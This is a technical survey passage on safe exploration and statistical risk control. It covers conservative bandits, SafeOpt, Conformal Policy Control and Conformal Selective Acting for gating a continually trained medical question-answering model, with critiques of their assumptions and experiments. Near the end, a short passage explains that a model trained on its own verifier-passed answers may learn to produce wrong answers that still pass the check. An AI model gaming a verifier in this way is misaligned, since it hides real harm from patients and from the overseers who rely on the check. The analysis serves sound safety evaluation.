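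In each round the learner picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards, or a default action with average reward $r_0$. Write $r(a_s)$ for the average reward of the action in round $s$. The constraint is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r(a_s)\;\ge\;\alpha\,t\,r_0\qquad\text{for every round } t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline that the learner must keep. (Some papers, including *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), use $\alpha$ for the share it may lose.)

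The learner does not know the averages on the left, so it uses lower confidence bounds. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) summarises the rule. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm suggests an action, and the learner takes it if the constraint would still hold and otherwise follows the baseline. The bounds must be time-uniform because the learner repeats this check in every round and its own earlier results determine how much data it has on each action.

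Suppose the clinic with treatments A and B knows that A helps 50% of patients but has never tried B, which in fact helps 70%. The clinic must keep at least 90% of the recoveries that A would have produced, or 0.45 per patient. Each patient on A therefore adds 0.05 to the clinic's margin. With no data on B, the clinic must allow for a recovery rate of zero, so the first patient on B uses up 0.45, and nine patients on A pay for that. Once $n$ patients have received B and the lower bound on its recovery rate is $L$, the next patient can receive B if

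$$0.05\,N_A\;\ge\;(n+1)(0.45-L),$$

where $N_A$ is the number of patients who have received A. The table uses the stitched boundary with a 5% error level and, to keep the arithmetic simple, an observed recovery rate on B of exactly 70% throughout.

| Patients on B so far | Lower bound for B | Patients on A needed before the next B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 6 | 0 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 70 |
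| 13 | 0.20 | 71 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 55 |
| 57 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first seven patients on B are numbers 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 70, the same rate as a fixed 10% ration. Then the lower bound rises above zero, and the clinic can give B more often. The required number of patients on A never exceeds 71, so the clinic can give B to everyone from patient 83 onwards. At that point it has tried B on only 11 people and has not shown that B is better than A, or even that B meets the 45% requirement. The margin from the earlier patients is large enough to cover the remaining uncertainty about B.

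If B helped only 30% of patients, the same rule would give it to 91 of the first 729 before the algorithm stopped choosing it. The expected loss would be 18 recoveries, about 5% of what A alone would have achieved. In either case, the learner can break the constraint only if the lower bound ever exceeds B's true rate, which has probability at most 5% over the whole run. With several untested treatments, the clinic would have to divide the 5% among them.

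This constraint limits only a running total, which is its weakness. After 1,000 patients on A, the clinic has a margin of 50 expected recoveries and may give an untested treatment to 111 people in a row, even if it helps none of them. A company can offset a bad month with earlier profits, but those 111 patients gain nothing from other people's recoveries. Resetting the margin to zero at regular intervals would limit such runs but slow exploration.

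The constraint also concerns expected rewards, so the actual rewards may be lower. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) considers tasks, such as health care and investment, that must avoid losses beyond the baseline "with certainty". It assumes that the default action gives a known constant reward. A learner could then explore without confidence bounds, by doing so only when the rewards already received would satisfy the constraint even if the next reward were zero. This is impossible in the clinic, because A's own outcomes are random.

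### SafePE and the cost of safety

A learner that checks the constraint in every round may also change its policy in every round, which is difficult for a large platform's infrastructure to support. Zhu and Kveton's algorithm, SafePE (Safe Phased-Elimination), works in phases instead. At the start of each phase, it computes a mix of actions that is as informative as possible about the remaining actions. The mix must satisfy the constraint even if every average reward lies at the worst point of its confidence interval from the previous phase. SafePE then plays the actions in blocks, starting with the default to build up margin. At the end of phase $h$, it drops any action whose estimated reward is at least $2\cdot 2^{-h}$ below the best estimate.

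With probability at least $1-\delta$, SafePE satisfies the same constraint as Wu and colleagues' learner in every round up to a known final round $T$. It runs at most $\log_2(2T)$ phases and switches policies at most $K+1$ times in each, where $K$ is the number of actions besides the default, so it makes on the order of $K\log T$ policy updates. With ten such actions and a million rounds, the limit is about 230 updates. Zhu and Kveton note that earlier safe algorithms could need a number of updates proportional to $T$.

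The regret of a learner is the expected reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. SafePE's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{KT}\,\log\frac{KT}{\delta}\;+\;\frac{K\log(KT/\delta)}{(1-\alpha)\,r_0}.$$

The first term is the reward lost to ordinary learning, and the second is the reward lost to the safety constraint. With a baseline reward of 0.5, the factor $1/[(1-\alpha)r_0]$ is 20 if the learner must keep 90% of the baseline and 200 if it must keep 99%. If we ignore the constants the bound omits, then with ten actions and 10,000 rounds the safety term is about 0.6 times the learning term at 90% and about 6 times at 99%. After a million rounds, each ratio is a tenth as large, so the loss from strict safety is large relative to the loss from learning mainly in short runs.

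This is the same order of regret as Wu and colleagues' algorithm, and it matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so SafePE's improvement is in the number of updates. SafePE's confidence intervals are wider than they need to be. They use a factor of $\log(KT^4/\delta)$ to cover every action and round. With ten actions, a million rounds, $\delta=0.05$ and 100,000 plays of an action, they are more than three times as wide as a two-sided stitched boundary that splits the same $\delta$ among the ten actions.

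SafePE also requires the default action's average reward in advance. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* covers both known and unknown baselines when rewards depend linearly on the features of each action. The paper notes that data from the baseline policy may be enough to estimate the baseline's own reward accurately, yet give good estimates only in "a limited subspace". Collecting more data under the old policy would not show whether a different kind of action is safe.

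Zhu and Kveton also show how to get more information from a given safety margin. Suppose the current policy takes three actions with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and exploration must keep 80% of its reward whatever the rewards are. Mixing in as much uniformly random choice as the constraint allows raises the rarest action's probability to 20.5%. Taking a fifth of each action's probability and dividing the total between the two rarest actions so that they are equally likely raises the minimum to 26%. This cuts the importance weight from 4.9 to 3.8 in a later off-policy test of a candidate that always takes the rarest action.

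### SafeOpt and the growing safe set

If a bad controller setting could break a robot, or a bad stimulation setting could hurt a patient, every trial has to be safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines SafeOpt, a popular algorithm from 2015 for such problems. SafeOpt uses noisy measurements to look for the setting $x$ with the highest value of an unknown function $f$, and may try only settings where $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. It starts from a few settings the operator already knows to be safe.

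To extend the safe range, SafeOpt needs a confidence band for $f$ and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast $f$ can change. Suppose the threshold is 5, $f$ changes by at most 2 per unit, and the lower bound at setting 3 is 7. Since $f$ cannot fall from 7 to 5 in less than one unit, every setting from 2 to 4 is safe. If the learner then measures at 4 and gets a lower bound of 6, the safe range extends to 4.5. A lower bound of 5.4 at 4.5 extends it to 4.7. SafeOpt always measures the setting with the widest band among the certified settings that might be the best or might extend the range.

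The learner can't cross unsafe settings to reach safe ones beyond them, so it finds the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best safe setting overall. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies the idea to robotics, allows several constraints and certifies a setting as safe only if it meets all of them. It proves that, with a finite number of settings, the learner eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen tolerance.

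The band comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting an estimate $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ after $t$ measurements. SafeOpt needs a multiplier $\beta_t$ such that

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t\ge1\big)\ge1-\delta .$$

This band is a confidence sequence for a whole function. It must hold at every setting because the learner uses it to choose where to measure next, and would otherwise tend to choose settings where it is wrong.

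### How practice departs from the theorem

Fiedler and colleagues report that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theorem's multiplier with a heuristic. Such an implementation loses its entire safety guarantee. The replacement is understandable because the multipliers in the usual proofs are so cautious that they can stop the learner from exploring at all. They also require an upper limit on the norm $\lVert f\rVert_k$, which measures how complex $f$ is relative to the model's assumptions, and engineers can rarely derive such a limit from what they know about a machine.

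A better multiplier follows from a 2012 doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

$$\beta_t=\lVert f\rVert_k+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac1\delta\det\big(I+K_t/\lambda\big)\Big)} .$$

$R$ limits the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the model, and the matrix $K_t$ contains the similarities between the measured settings. Everything here except the norm is computable.

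After 100 measurements at one setting, with $R$, $\lambda$ and the model's initial variance all equal to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.1. The usual rule of two standard deviations gives a margin of 0.2. With a norm of 2 and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives a multiplier of 5.9 and a margin of 0.59. If the norm is actually 10, the margin should be 1.38. Measurements cannot rule out the larger norm, because a function that looks smooth at all the measured points may dip sharply between them.

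Fiedler and colleagues propose two repairs for these problems. Real-β-SafeOpt uses modern computable bounds in the algorithm itself, which restores the guarantee for users who can supply a valid limit on the norm. LoSBO, for "Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization", removes the norm from the safety argument and uses the Lipschitz constant to decide which settings are safe. For example, if measurement errors are known never to exceed 0.5, a reading of 7 means that $f$ is at least 6.5 at that setting. With the same threshold and Lipschitz constant as before, every setting within 0.75 units of it is then safe. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among safe settings, but if it is wrong, the learner only wastes measurements.

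In their experiments, LoSBO was safe and outperformed the state of the art on several classes of functions. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, handles moderately high-dimensional problems, where SafeOpt's discrete list of settings becomes impractical. A Lipschitz constant is easier to think about than a norm, since an engineer may know how quickly a machine can respond to a change in its settings. But it is still an assumption, and LoSBO can try an unsafe setting if the true function is steeper than the engineer believes.

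### Limiting an untested policy with a safe one

A language model that proposes proteins or answers questions has too many possible outputs for SafeOpt's map of settings. *Conformal Policy Control* works with probabilities of actions instead. It assumes that the operator has a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose average risk is already within the limit, and an optimised policy $\pi$ that nobody has tested. The method deploys a compromise,

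$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big),$$

which cuts back the actions that the new policy takes much more often than the safe one. A very small $\beta$ reproduces the safe policy and a very large one reproduces the optimised policy.

In the earlier clinic with two doses, the safe policy gives the high dose to 20% of patients. Suppose the optimised policy would give it to 90%. The compromise is the safe policy when $\beta=0.125$, gives the high dose to half the patients when $\beta=0.5$, and is the optimised policy when $\beta=4.5$.

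The method chooses $\beta$ by starting at the safe end and increasing it step by step. At each step, it uses importance weights to estimate the compromise's risk from the safe policy's records, adding one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome. It stops before the estimate exceeds the limit. From the clinic's 1,000 records, the estimated risk is 10% on the high dose and 2% on the standard dose. With a 5% limit, the search stops at $\beta\approx0.27$, which gives the high dose to about 35% of patients. If those estimates were exact, the limit would allow 37.5%.

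A high-confidence test would allow much less. With the same records, a single test at the 5% level, based on the normal approximation, would pass a fixed candidate only if it gave the high dose to at most about 24% of patients. The gap exists because *Conformal Policy Control* bounds only the expected risk, averaged over the calibration data the operator might have received. If 1,000 clinics used a method with an expected-risk bound of 5%, 500 of them could have harm rates of 8%, provided the other 500 had rates of 2%. A high-probability certificate with $\delta=0.05$ would let about 50 of the clinics exceed the limit, by any amount.

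The expected-risk bound is also not exactly the limit that the user sets. For losses between 0 and 1 and a limit $\tau$, the theorem gives

$$\mathbb E[\text{loss}]\le\tau+\max(\tau,\,1-\tau)\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration record is replaced by another. If that change is 1%, a 5% limit becomes a bound of 5.95%. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute over several rounds, so the published algorithm approximates them. The experiments therefore have to show that the approximation keeps the risk under control.

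The most demanding experiment imitates protein design. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposes sequences of 32 tokens, and a synthetic test function scores each sequence or declares it infeasible. After each round, the researchers trained the model further on the results. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With *Conformal Policy Control*, the share stayed close to the user's limit while the scores kept improving. Limits above 60% gave slightly better scores than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

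In a separate experiment on selecting training data for three prediction tasks, the method kept the rate of constraint violations at the 20% limit and still reduced prediction error, sometimes below that of the uncontrolled learner.

These limits make sense where a violation wastes one laboratory test. They are far from the 5% or 2% limits in the medical examples, where violations are rare and 1,000 records from the safe policy may contain only a few dozen harms to calibrate on. The compromise can also allow less of an action when there are fewer records of it.

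## Deciding when a language model that keeps training may answer

*Conformal Policy Control* makes an untested model safer by changing the probabilities of its outputs. An operator can instead leave those probabilities unchanged and withhold answers whose confidence score falls below a threshold. This suits a language model that keeps training during use, because the operator can raise or lower the threshold as evidence arrives. The safety test has to establish how low the threshold may be.

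In the batch setting, the operator scores a fixed set of answers whose correctness is known. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold and picks the largest threshold whose bound meets the target. An online version has to repeat this choice as the stream of answers grows.

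### One betting game per threshold

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, built such a version. One of their examples is a safety filter for a language model. A classifier gives each response a risk score, and the system releases the response if the score is at or below a threshold $q$. Otherwise the user gets a default reply. Write $\alpha$ for the limit on harm and let $R_i(q)$ be 1 if response $i$ is harmful and threshold $q$ would release it, and 0 otherwise. Each threshold has its own betting game, and all the games use the same responses:

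$$W_t(q)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(\alpha-R_i(q))\big).$$

The system certifies a threshold when the threshold's wealth reaches $1/\delta$. It starts at the strictest threshold and moves to the most permissive one it can reach without passing an uncertified threshold.

With this order, the system doesn't need to divide $\delta$ among the thresholds. To release at any unsafe threshold, it must first falsely certify the strictest unsafe one. That error occurs in a single game, so Ville's inequality limits its probability to $\delta$ however many thresholds there are.

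Xu and colleagues assume monotonicity: loosening the filter never reduces expected harm or usefulness. They also assume that the strictest setting causes no harm, so the system can start safely. A single boundary then separates safe thresholds from unsafe ones, and the best threshold lies on it. Monotonicity always holds for this measure of harm, because a looser filter releases everything a stricter one would and possibly more.

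Their theorem also assumes that cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They leave drift to future work.

### Buying only the useful labels

Having experts judge whether each response was harmful is expensive, so Xu and colleagues let the system look at each case and then choose the probability of requesting a label. A labelled harm that had a 30% chance of being labelled counts as $1/0.3\approx3.3$ harms, and an unlabelled case counts as zero. This is importance weighting applied to labels instead of actions. Because the method weights harms directly, the weights need a known maximum, so the probability of requesting a label must stay above some minimum.

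The best probability of labelling a response is proportional to the standard deviation of its harm, given what the system knows about the case. A released response with a 50% chance of being harmful has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one with a 2% chance has 0.14, so the first should be labelled about 3.6 times as often. A response that the threshold under test would block has a standard deviation of zero, because it counts as harmless whatever its label. The system can estimate these standard deviations from the model's own probabilities, and poor estimates only slow the test.

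The experiments used a 10% limit, a 5% error level and a budget of labels for 30% of cases. One was a simulation with 100 trials of 2,500 labels each. Another used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the system had to output a short list of labels that usually contained the right one. With the same number of labels, the two policies guided by a model got closer to the best threshold than policies that labelled every case or a random 30%. Every method chose an unsafe threshold in fewer than 5% of trials.

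### Errors over all outputs and errors among released answers

Xu and colleagues limit the share of all outputs that are both released and harmful. A patient who reads a hospital's answers cares about a different rate, the share of released answers that are wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this second rate the selective risk and the share of questions answered the coverage.

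Suppose a hospital's assistant receives 1,000 questions and releases 200 answers, 40 of which are wrong. The error rate is 4% over all questions, which meets a 5% limit, but 20% among released answers. If the assistant releases only 100 answers and 40 are wrong, the rate over all questions is still 4%, but the rate among released answers doubles to 40%.

The simulation by Xu and colleagues contains a similar gap. Each case has a known probability of being good, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule accepts cases whose probability is above a cutoff. With false acceptances limited to 10% of all cases, the best cutoff is about 0.55. The rule then accepts 45% of cases, so false acceptances make up 22% of accepted cases. This meets the method's guarantee, but a guarantee over all cases would not satisfy the hospital.

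To limit the rate among released answers, the test can use a simple rearrangement. The rate is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$\Pr(\text{released and wrong})-\alpha\Pr(\text{released})\le0 ,$$

provided that the system releases something. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses this form in batch. In the example, 40 wrong answers minus 5% of 200 leaves an excess of 30, so the assistant fails.

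*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead bounds the two probabilities separately and divides one bound by the other, which gives a looser limit than necessary. Suppose a system released 400 of 1,000 answers and 10 of the 400 were wrong. Two separate Hoeffding bounds that share a 5% error level give an upper limit of 14.8% on the error rate among released answers. A single Hoeffding bound at the same level, computed on the 400 released answers, gives 8.6%.

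The system may also have to withhold a lot. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the minimum. If the model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all questions, then even a filter that withholds only wrong answers must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them. A model that is wrong 24% of the time needs to withhold at least 20% of its answers to meet a 5% limit, and more if its confidence is a poor guide to its errors.

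### Conformal Selective Acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a test for released answers from a model that is still changing. Their example is a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and updates it every week on local data, using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights. An automatic verifier checks the dosages, contraindications and citations in each answer and passes or fails it. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail.

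Conformal Selective Acting, or CSA, takes each answer through four steps:

1. The model proposes an answer with a score $s_t$, where a low score means high confidence.
2. CSA releases the answer if $s_t$ is at or below the current threshold. If no threshold has a certificate yet, it withholds everything.
3. The verifier checks the answer, whether or not CSA released it.
4. CSA updates the wealth of each threshold, and then the hospital may update the model and the score.

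In the experiments the score came from asking the model the same question five or eight times and measuring how much the answers disagreed.

For each threshold $q$ on a fixed list, let $A_t(q)$ be 1 if $s_t\le q$ and 0 otherwise, and let $V_t$ be 1 if the answer passes. The gated increment is

$$X_t(q)=A_t(q)\big[(1-V_t)-\alpha\big].$$

It is $-\alpha$ for a pass, $1-\alpha$ for a failure, and 0 if the threshold would have withheld the answer. The wealth of the threshold is the e-process

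$$E_t(q)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1-\lambda_i(q)X_i(q)\big).$$

The bet is $-\hat\mu/(1-\alpha)^2$, limited to the range from 0 to $1/[2(1-\alpha)]$, where $\hat\mu$ is the average increment so far over the answers that the threshold would have released.

The table follows six answers with a 20% limit, the limit Khosravi and Huo use for several tests. The score is the share of five attempts that disagree with the majority. The strict threshold is 0.2 and the loose one is 0.4.

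| Answer | Score | Verifier | Strict bet | Strict wealth | Loose bet | Loose wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | fail | gate closed | 1 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2 | pass | 0.31 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.8 | fail | gate closed | 1.06 | gate closed | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | pass | 0.31 | 1.13 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.2 | fail | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.75 |

The first bet is always zero because there is no average yet. Answer 2 reduces the loose threshold's wealth by a quarter ($0.3125\times0.8=0.25$). The threshold's average increment is then positive, so its bet is zero until later passes bring the average below zero. Answer 4 would have failed, but it doesn't count against either threshold because neither would have released it.

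CSA divides the error level among the thresholds. With 15 thresholds and $\delta=0.10$, the published algorithm gives each one $\delta/30$, so a threshold needs a wealth of 300. (The table of experimental settings lists $\delta/15$ instead, which would require 150.) CSA then releases answers at the largest certified threshold. Unlike the method of Xu and colleagues, it does not wait for all the stricter thresholds to be certified, which can save time because few answers pass a strict threshold and evidence about it accumulates slowly. However, dividing the error level makes each test slower, since reaching a wealth of 300 takes about 1.9 times as long as reaching 20.

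Whether a hospital needs CSA depends on when its answers are checked. If the check is fast and needs no human, the hospital can run it before release and block every failed answer. CSA is useful when the verdict comes after release, for instance from a slow judge or an overnight review. In the experiments, the verifier compared answers with an answer key, which a working hospital would not have.

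### Slow certificates at strict limits

A threshold can be certified after 96 passes in a row with a 20% limit, but it needs more than 2,000 with the hospital's 5% limit. CSA's bets are too small when failures are rare, because the formula divides by $(1-\alpha)^2$, the largest possible squared increment, while the best bet would divide by something close to the actual variance. At a 5% limit, the bet can never exceed 0.055.

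If answers below the threshold fail 2% of the time, these bets need roughly 5,800 answers to reach a wealth of 300, while the constant bet of 0.632 from the earlier example needs about 470. Khosravi and Huo prove that CSA's certification time is "rate-optimal", meaning that it depends on the safety margin and the error level in the same way as the best possible time. That result ignores constant factors, and here these bets take about 12 times as many answers as the constant bet. The hospital could fix this with larger bets within the allowed range, and the test would stay valid.

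### What a certificate means after an update

CSA tests the hypothesis that a threshold was unsafe at every round so far. Rejecting it supports the conclusion that the threshold was safe at one or more of those rounds. If the model is fixed, a threshold that is safe at one round is safe at all of them. But when the model keeps changing, this conclusion is much weaker than the claim that the threshold is safe now.

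Suppose that a model passes 96 checks in a row in the first week, and CSA certifies a threshold under a 20% failure limit. The weekly update then damages the model, and 60% of the next 100 answers fail. The threshold is now unsafe, both at the current failure rate and at the average rate of about 31% over both weeks. The certificate was correct when issued, because the model was safe in the first week. But the basic version of CSA never withdraws a certificate, so this one still applies to the same score, such as 0.2, even though the model that produces the scores has changed.

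*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) draws the same distinction for two forecasters, between the claim that one never beats the other at any step and the claim that it doesn't beat the other on average. The paper builds confidence sequences for the average difference, which stay valid however the forecasters and the world change. A hospital could track its average failure rate in the same way without assuming that the rate is stable. But as with a policy's average value, the average failure rate can be low while the current rate is high.

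To get from "safe at some round" to "safe now", Khosravi and Huo add several assumptions:

- **Predictability.** The hospital fixes the model and the score before each verdict and updates them only between rounds.
- **Monotonicity.** At every round, the failure rate among released answers does not fall as the threshold loosens. This is not automatic for released answers, because a model can be most confident about a topic on which it is often wrong. Khosravi and Huo rely on a one-time calibration of the score, which later updates can spoil.
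- **Stability.** The largest safe threshold never moves down during an epoch, the period between restarts of the test. In the basic version, the whole deployment is one epoch.

The result depends mostly on the stability assumption, which is that a threshold stays safe once it is safe. This means no update may make the model worse in the range that matters, but whether updates do so is close to what an operator would want the test to find out.

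The researchers' own data do not support it. In a live run on mathematics problems, they trained the model after every 100 answers, and its accuracy over eight rounds was 47%, 56%, 43%, 52%, 40%, 52%, 48% and 52%. They estimate that the largest safe threshold dropped three times and that the failure rate near the threshold worsened by a total of 40 percentage points. They describe this total as bounded, but eight rounds are too few to tell whether it would keep growing.

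The theorem also has a term for drift, which the operator declares in advance. But the proof still relies on stability to show that every released answer came from a threshold that was safe at the time, so it fails without stability even if the term is included, and the term is unnecessary when stability holds. The term can also loosen the bound a lot, because its recommended size is the total worsening within an epoch. If the mathematics run counts as one epoch, a 40% limit becomes a bound of 80%. The researchers set the term to zero in their experiments.

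A second version of CSA restarts all its tests at preset times, with a suggested spacing of 1,000 to 2,000 answers. This limits how long an outdated certificate can last, but with the small bets, evidence builds up too slowly for that spacing. At a 5% limit, certifying a threshold whose answers never fail takes about 2,000 answers in the first epoch and about 2,500 in the second, because later epochs get smaller shares of $\delta$. The hospital's model would never answer again after the first restart, because each later epoch would end before any threshold could be certified.

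Some assumption about change is unavoidable. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) lets an adversary choose the data and acknowledges that no method can generally keep the error rate among released answers strictly below a limit. Its goal is instead a total violation that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The hospital could also meet its contract without a statistical test, because the contract concerns answers already released and the verifier's log shows how many of those failed. After an agreed number of initial answers, the hospital would release another only if the failure rate would stay within 5% even if that answer failed. This requires each verdict to arrive before the next release. Like a conservative bandit using up its margin, the hospital could release many bad answers in a row under this rule after a good period. A certificate is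 more useful than this count only if it predicts how the next answers will do, and for a changing model that prediction depends on stability.

### A bound with a shrinking slack

Even when all the assumptions hold, CSA does not guarantee a failure rate of at most $\alpha$. No method that releases answers could guarantee this from the start. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 5%. A model that fails 2% of the time has a 32% chance of at least one failure in its first 19 released answers, and one failure in 19 is already above 5%.

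For $N$ released answers and no drift term, the theorem gives, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ and at every moment at once,

$$\text{failure rate}\;\le\;\alpha+c_1\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln(eN+e)}{N}}+c_2\,\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln(eN+e)}{N} .$$

Khosravi and Huo do not give the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so an operator cannot compute the bound from this formula. The proof does contain enough detail to work out a usable slack. Like the stitched boundary, it uses blocks that double in size. At the end of a block, when $N=2^{k+1}$, the slack is

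$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big((k+1)(k+2)/\delta\big)}{2N}} .$$

The table uses $\delta=0.10$, as in the experiments, so the bounds hold with a probability of at least 80%.

| Released answers | Slack | Bound with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 15.7 points | 20.7% |
| 1,024 | 5.8 points | 10.8% |
| 8,192 | 2.1 points | 7.1% |
| 65,536 | 0.8 points | 5.8% |

After 1,000 released answers, the hospital's guaranteed bound is about twice the limit in its contract. Reducing the slack to one point takes about 42,000 released answers. Withholding more answers does not reduce the slack, because it depends only on the released ones.

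### The experiments

Khosravi and Huo ran 480 streams, one for each combination of eight question sets, six failure-rate limits from 5% to 30%, and ten repetitions. Each stream went through the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, and the model did not change. They counted a violation if the failure rate among released answers rose above the limit after the first 500 releases. CSA had no violations, while NEX-Conf, which weights past data to allow for drift but whose guarantee holds only at each single time rather than at all times together, had 142.

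The main comparison uses one limit per question set. Each cell gives the share of answers released and the failure rate among them. ConfFact is a batch method with a fixed threshold.

| Question set | Limit | CSA | ConfFact | NEX-Conf | NEX-Conf violations in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 20% | 39.4% / 11.4% | 28.4% / 8.0% | 56.5% / 17.2% | 0 |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 20% | 63.5% / 15.1% | 34.8% / 7.6% | 81.9% / 18.8% | 1 |
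| TAT-QA (finance) | 20% | 49.9% / 8.2% | 50.1% / 8.2% | 52.2% / 8.7% | 0 |
| MedNLI (clinical notes) | 20% | 28.9% / 6.7% | 76.8% / 13.5% | 92.5% / 18.3% | 1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 5% | 71.7% / 2.6% | 9.0% / 0.3% | 97.6% / 4.4% | 1 |
| HEAD-QA (health exams) | 20% | 62.2% / 16.2% | none released | 75.7% / 18.1% | 0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 10% | 56.2% / 7.8% | none released | 97.8% / 9.3% | 2 |
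| CaseHOLD (law) | 25% | 49.8% / 20.3% | 22.6% / 11.3% | 53.8% / 22.4% | 0 |

CSA usually released more answers than the batch method, but on MedNLI it released less than half as many, even though the batch method also stayed well within the limit. At these limits, NEX-Conf released more answers than CSA on every question set, with 5 violations in 80 runs. CSA's own theorem allows a failure in up to 20% of runs, so an operator willing to accept that risk might prefer NEX-Conf here, although its record was much worse at other limits.

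The choice of limits favours CSA when counting refusals. CSA released nothing in 15 of the 48 combinations of question set and limit. At a 5% limit, the hospital's own figure, it released answers only on GSM8K and on none of the medical question sets, partly because the models were wrong too often. On MedQA the model failed 31.5% of the time, so by Kotte's formula any filter would have to withhold at least 28% of answers to reach 5%. The small bets probably also contributed.

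Another 160 streams used 16 unfavourable settings, such as easy questions followed by hard ones. CSA again had no violations, compared with 99 for NEX-Conf and 40 for LTT, another batch method. But CSA released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. Its average failure rate was 3.2% with those settings counted as zero, and about 7.3% over the other seven. Kotte found a similar pattern when moving thresholds between datasets on which the model was wrong too often. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, as did a method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome, while an anytime-valid monitor certified none.

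The five live runs come closest to the hospital's situation. The models generated 10,300 answers in total, and the researchers updated the models with LoRA after every 100 answers.

| Live run | Limit | Failures with no filter | CSA | ConfFact | NEX-Conf | NEX-Conf violations in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 40% | 51.2% | 53.3% / 32.2% | 5.9% / 27.6% | 90.7% / 43.1% | 18 |
| MedQA | 25% | 28.7% | 52.0% / 19.8% | 25.5% / 8.5% | 79.8% / 23.6% | 6 |
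| HEAD-QA | 30% | 28.5% | 90.9% / 27.2% | 48.6% / 14.2% | 97.0% / 27.7% | 1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 15% | 19.0% | 64.7% / 10.1% | 60.8% / 8.2% | 81.4% / 12.8% | 0 |
| CaseHOLD | 35% | 38.3% | 59.7% / 28.5% | 33.0% / 14.3% | 83.3% / 33.6% | 6 |

CSA had no reported violations in these runs and released at least half of the answers in each. The limits are loose, though. On HEAD-QA, the model failed less often than the limit allowed even without a filter, and when the researchers lowered the limit to 25%, CSA released nothing.

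The live runs are also a weaker test of changing models than their name suggests. Each of the 20 repetitions replayed the recorded answers five times in shuffled order. Shuffling mixes answers from before and after each update, so a bad update no longer produces a stretch of worse answers. A harder test would replay the answers in their original order and include an update that damages the model just after a threshold is certified.

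Violations are also counted inconsistently. For most runs, a violation is any rise above the limit after the first 500 releases, but for the MATH run it is a rise above the limit plus the theorem's slack. CSA's failure rate in the MATH run peaked at 57.7% against a 40% limit, yet the table lists no violations. The proof gives a slack of only about 8 points at 500 released answers, so the count must have used either a larger slack or a different starting point.

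### What a verifier can miss

All of these rates measure how often answers fail the verifier. A dosage check can pass an answer that gives the right dose of the wrong drug, or one that leaves out an urgent diagnosis. Suppose 4% of released answers fail the check, and the check catches 60% of harmful answers with no false alarms. The true rate of harmful answers is then 6.7%, which is above the limit, and collecting more data with the same check will not reveal this. In the multiple-choice experiments, a random guess among four options also passes a quarter of the time.

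Training can make this worse. In the live runs, the researchers trained each model on its own answers that had passed the check, so a model may learn to produce more of the wrong answers that pass. The measured failure rate could then fall while the true rate rises, and CSA would release more answers as a result.

Khosravi and Huo tested a noisy verifier by randomly flipping up to 20% of its verdicts, and the failure rate stayed below the limit. Random errors are less dangerous than consistently passing one type of harmful answer, which lowers the observed failure rate. If the true failure rate is 10%, randomly flipping 20% of verdicts raises the observed rate to 26%, which makes the test more cautious.

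A better check, such as review by a clinician, would be too expensive for every answer. The hospital could send a random sample to clinicians and weight their verdicts as Xu and colleagues do. Khosravi and Huo tested random sampling with an automatic verifier on 200 mathematics problems, with a 40% limit on the failure rate. The first certificate came after an average of 70 answers when every answer was checked, and after 705 answers when a tenth were checked. The final failure rate stayed within the limit on average, but runs with a violation rose from 1 in 20 to 6 in 20.

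## Detecting that a certified model has become unsafe

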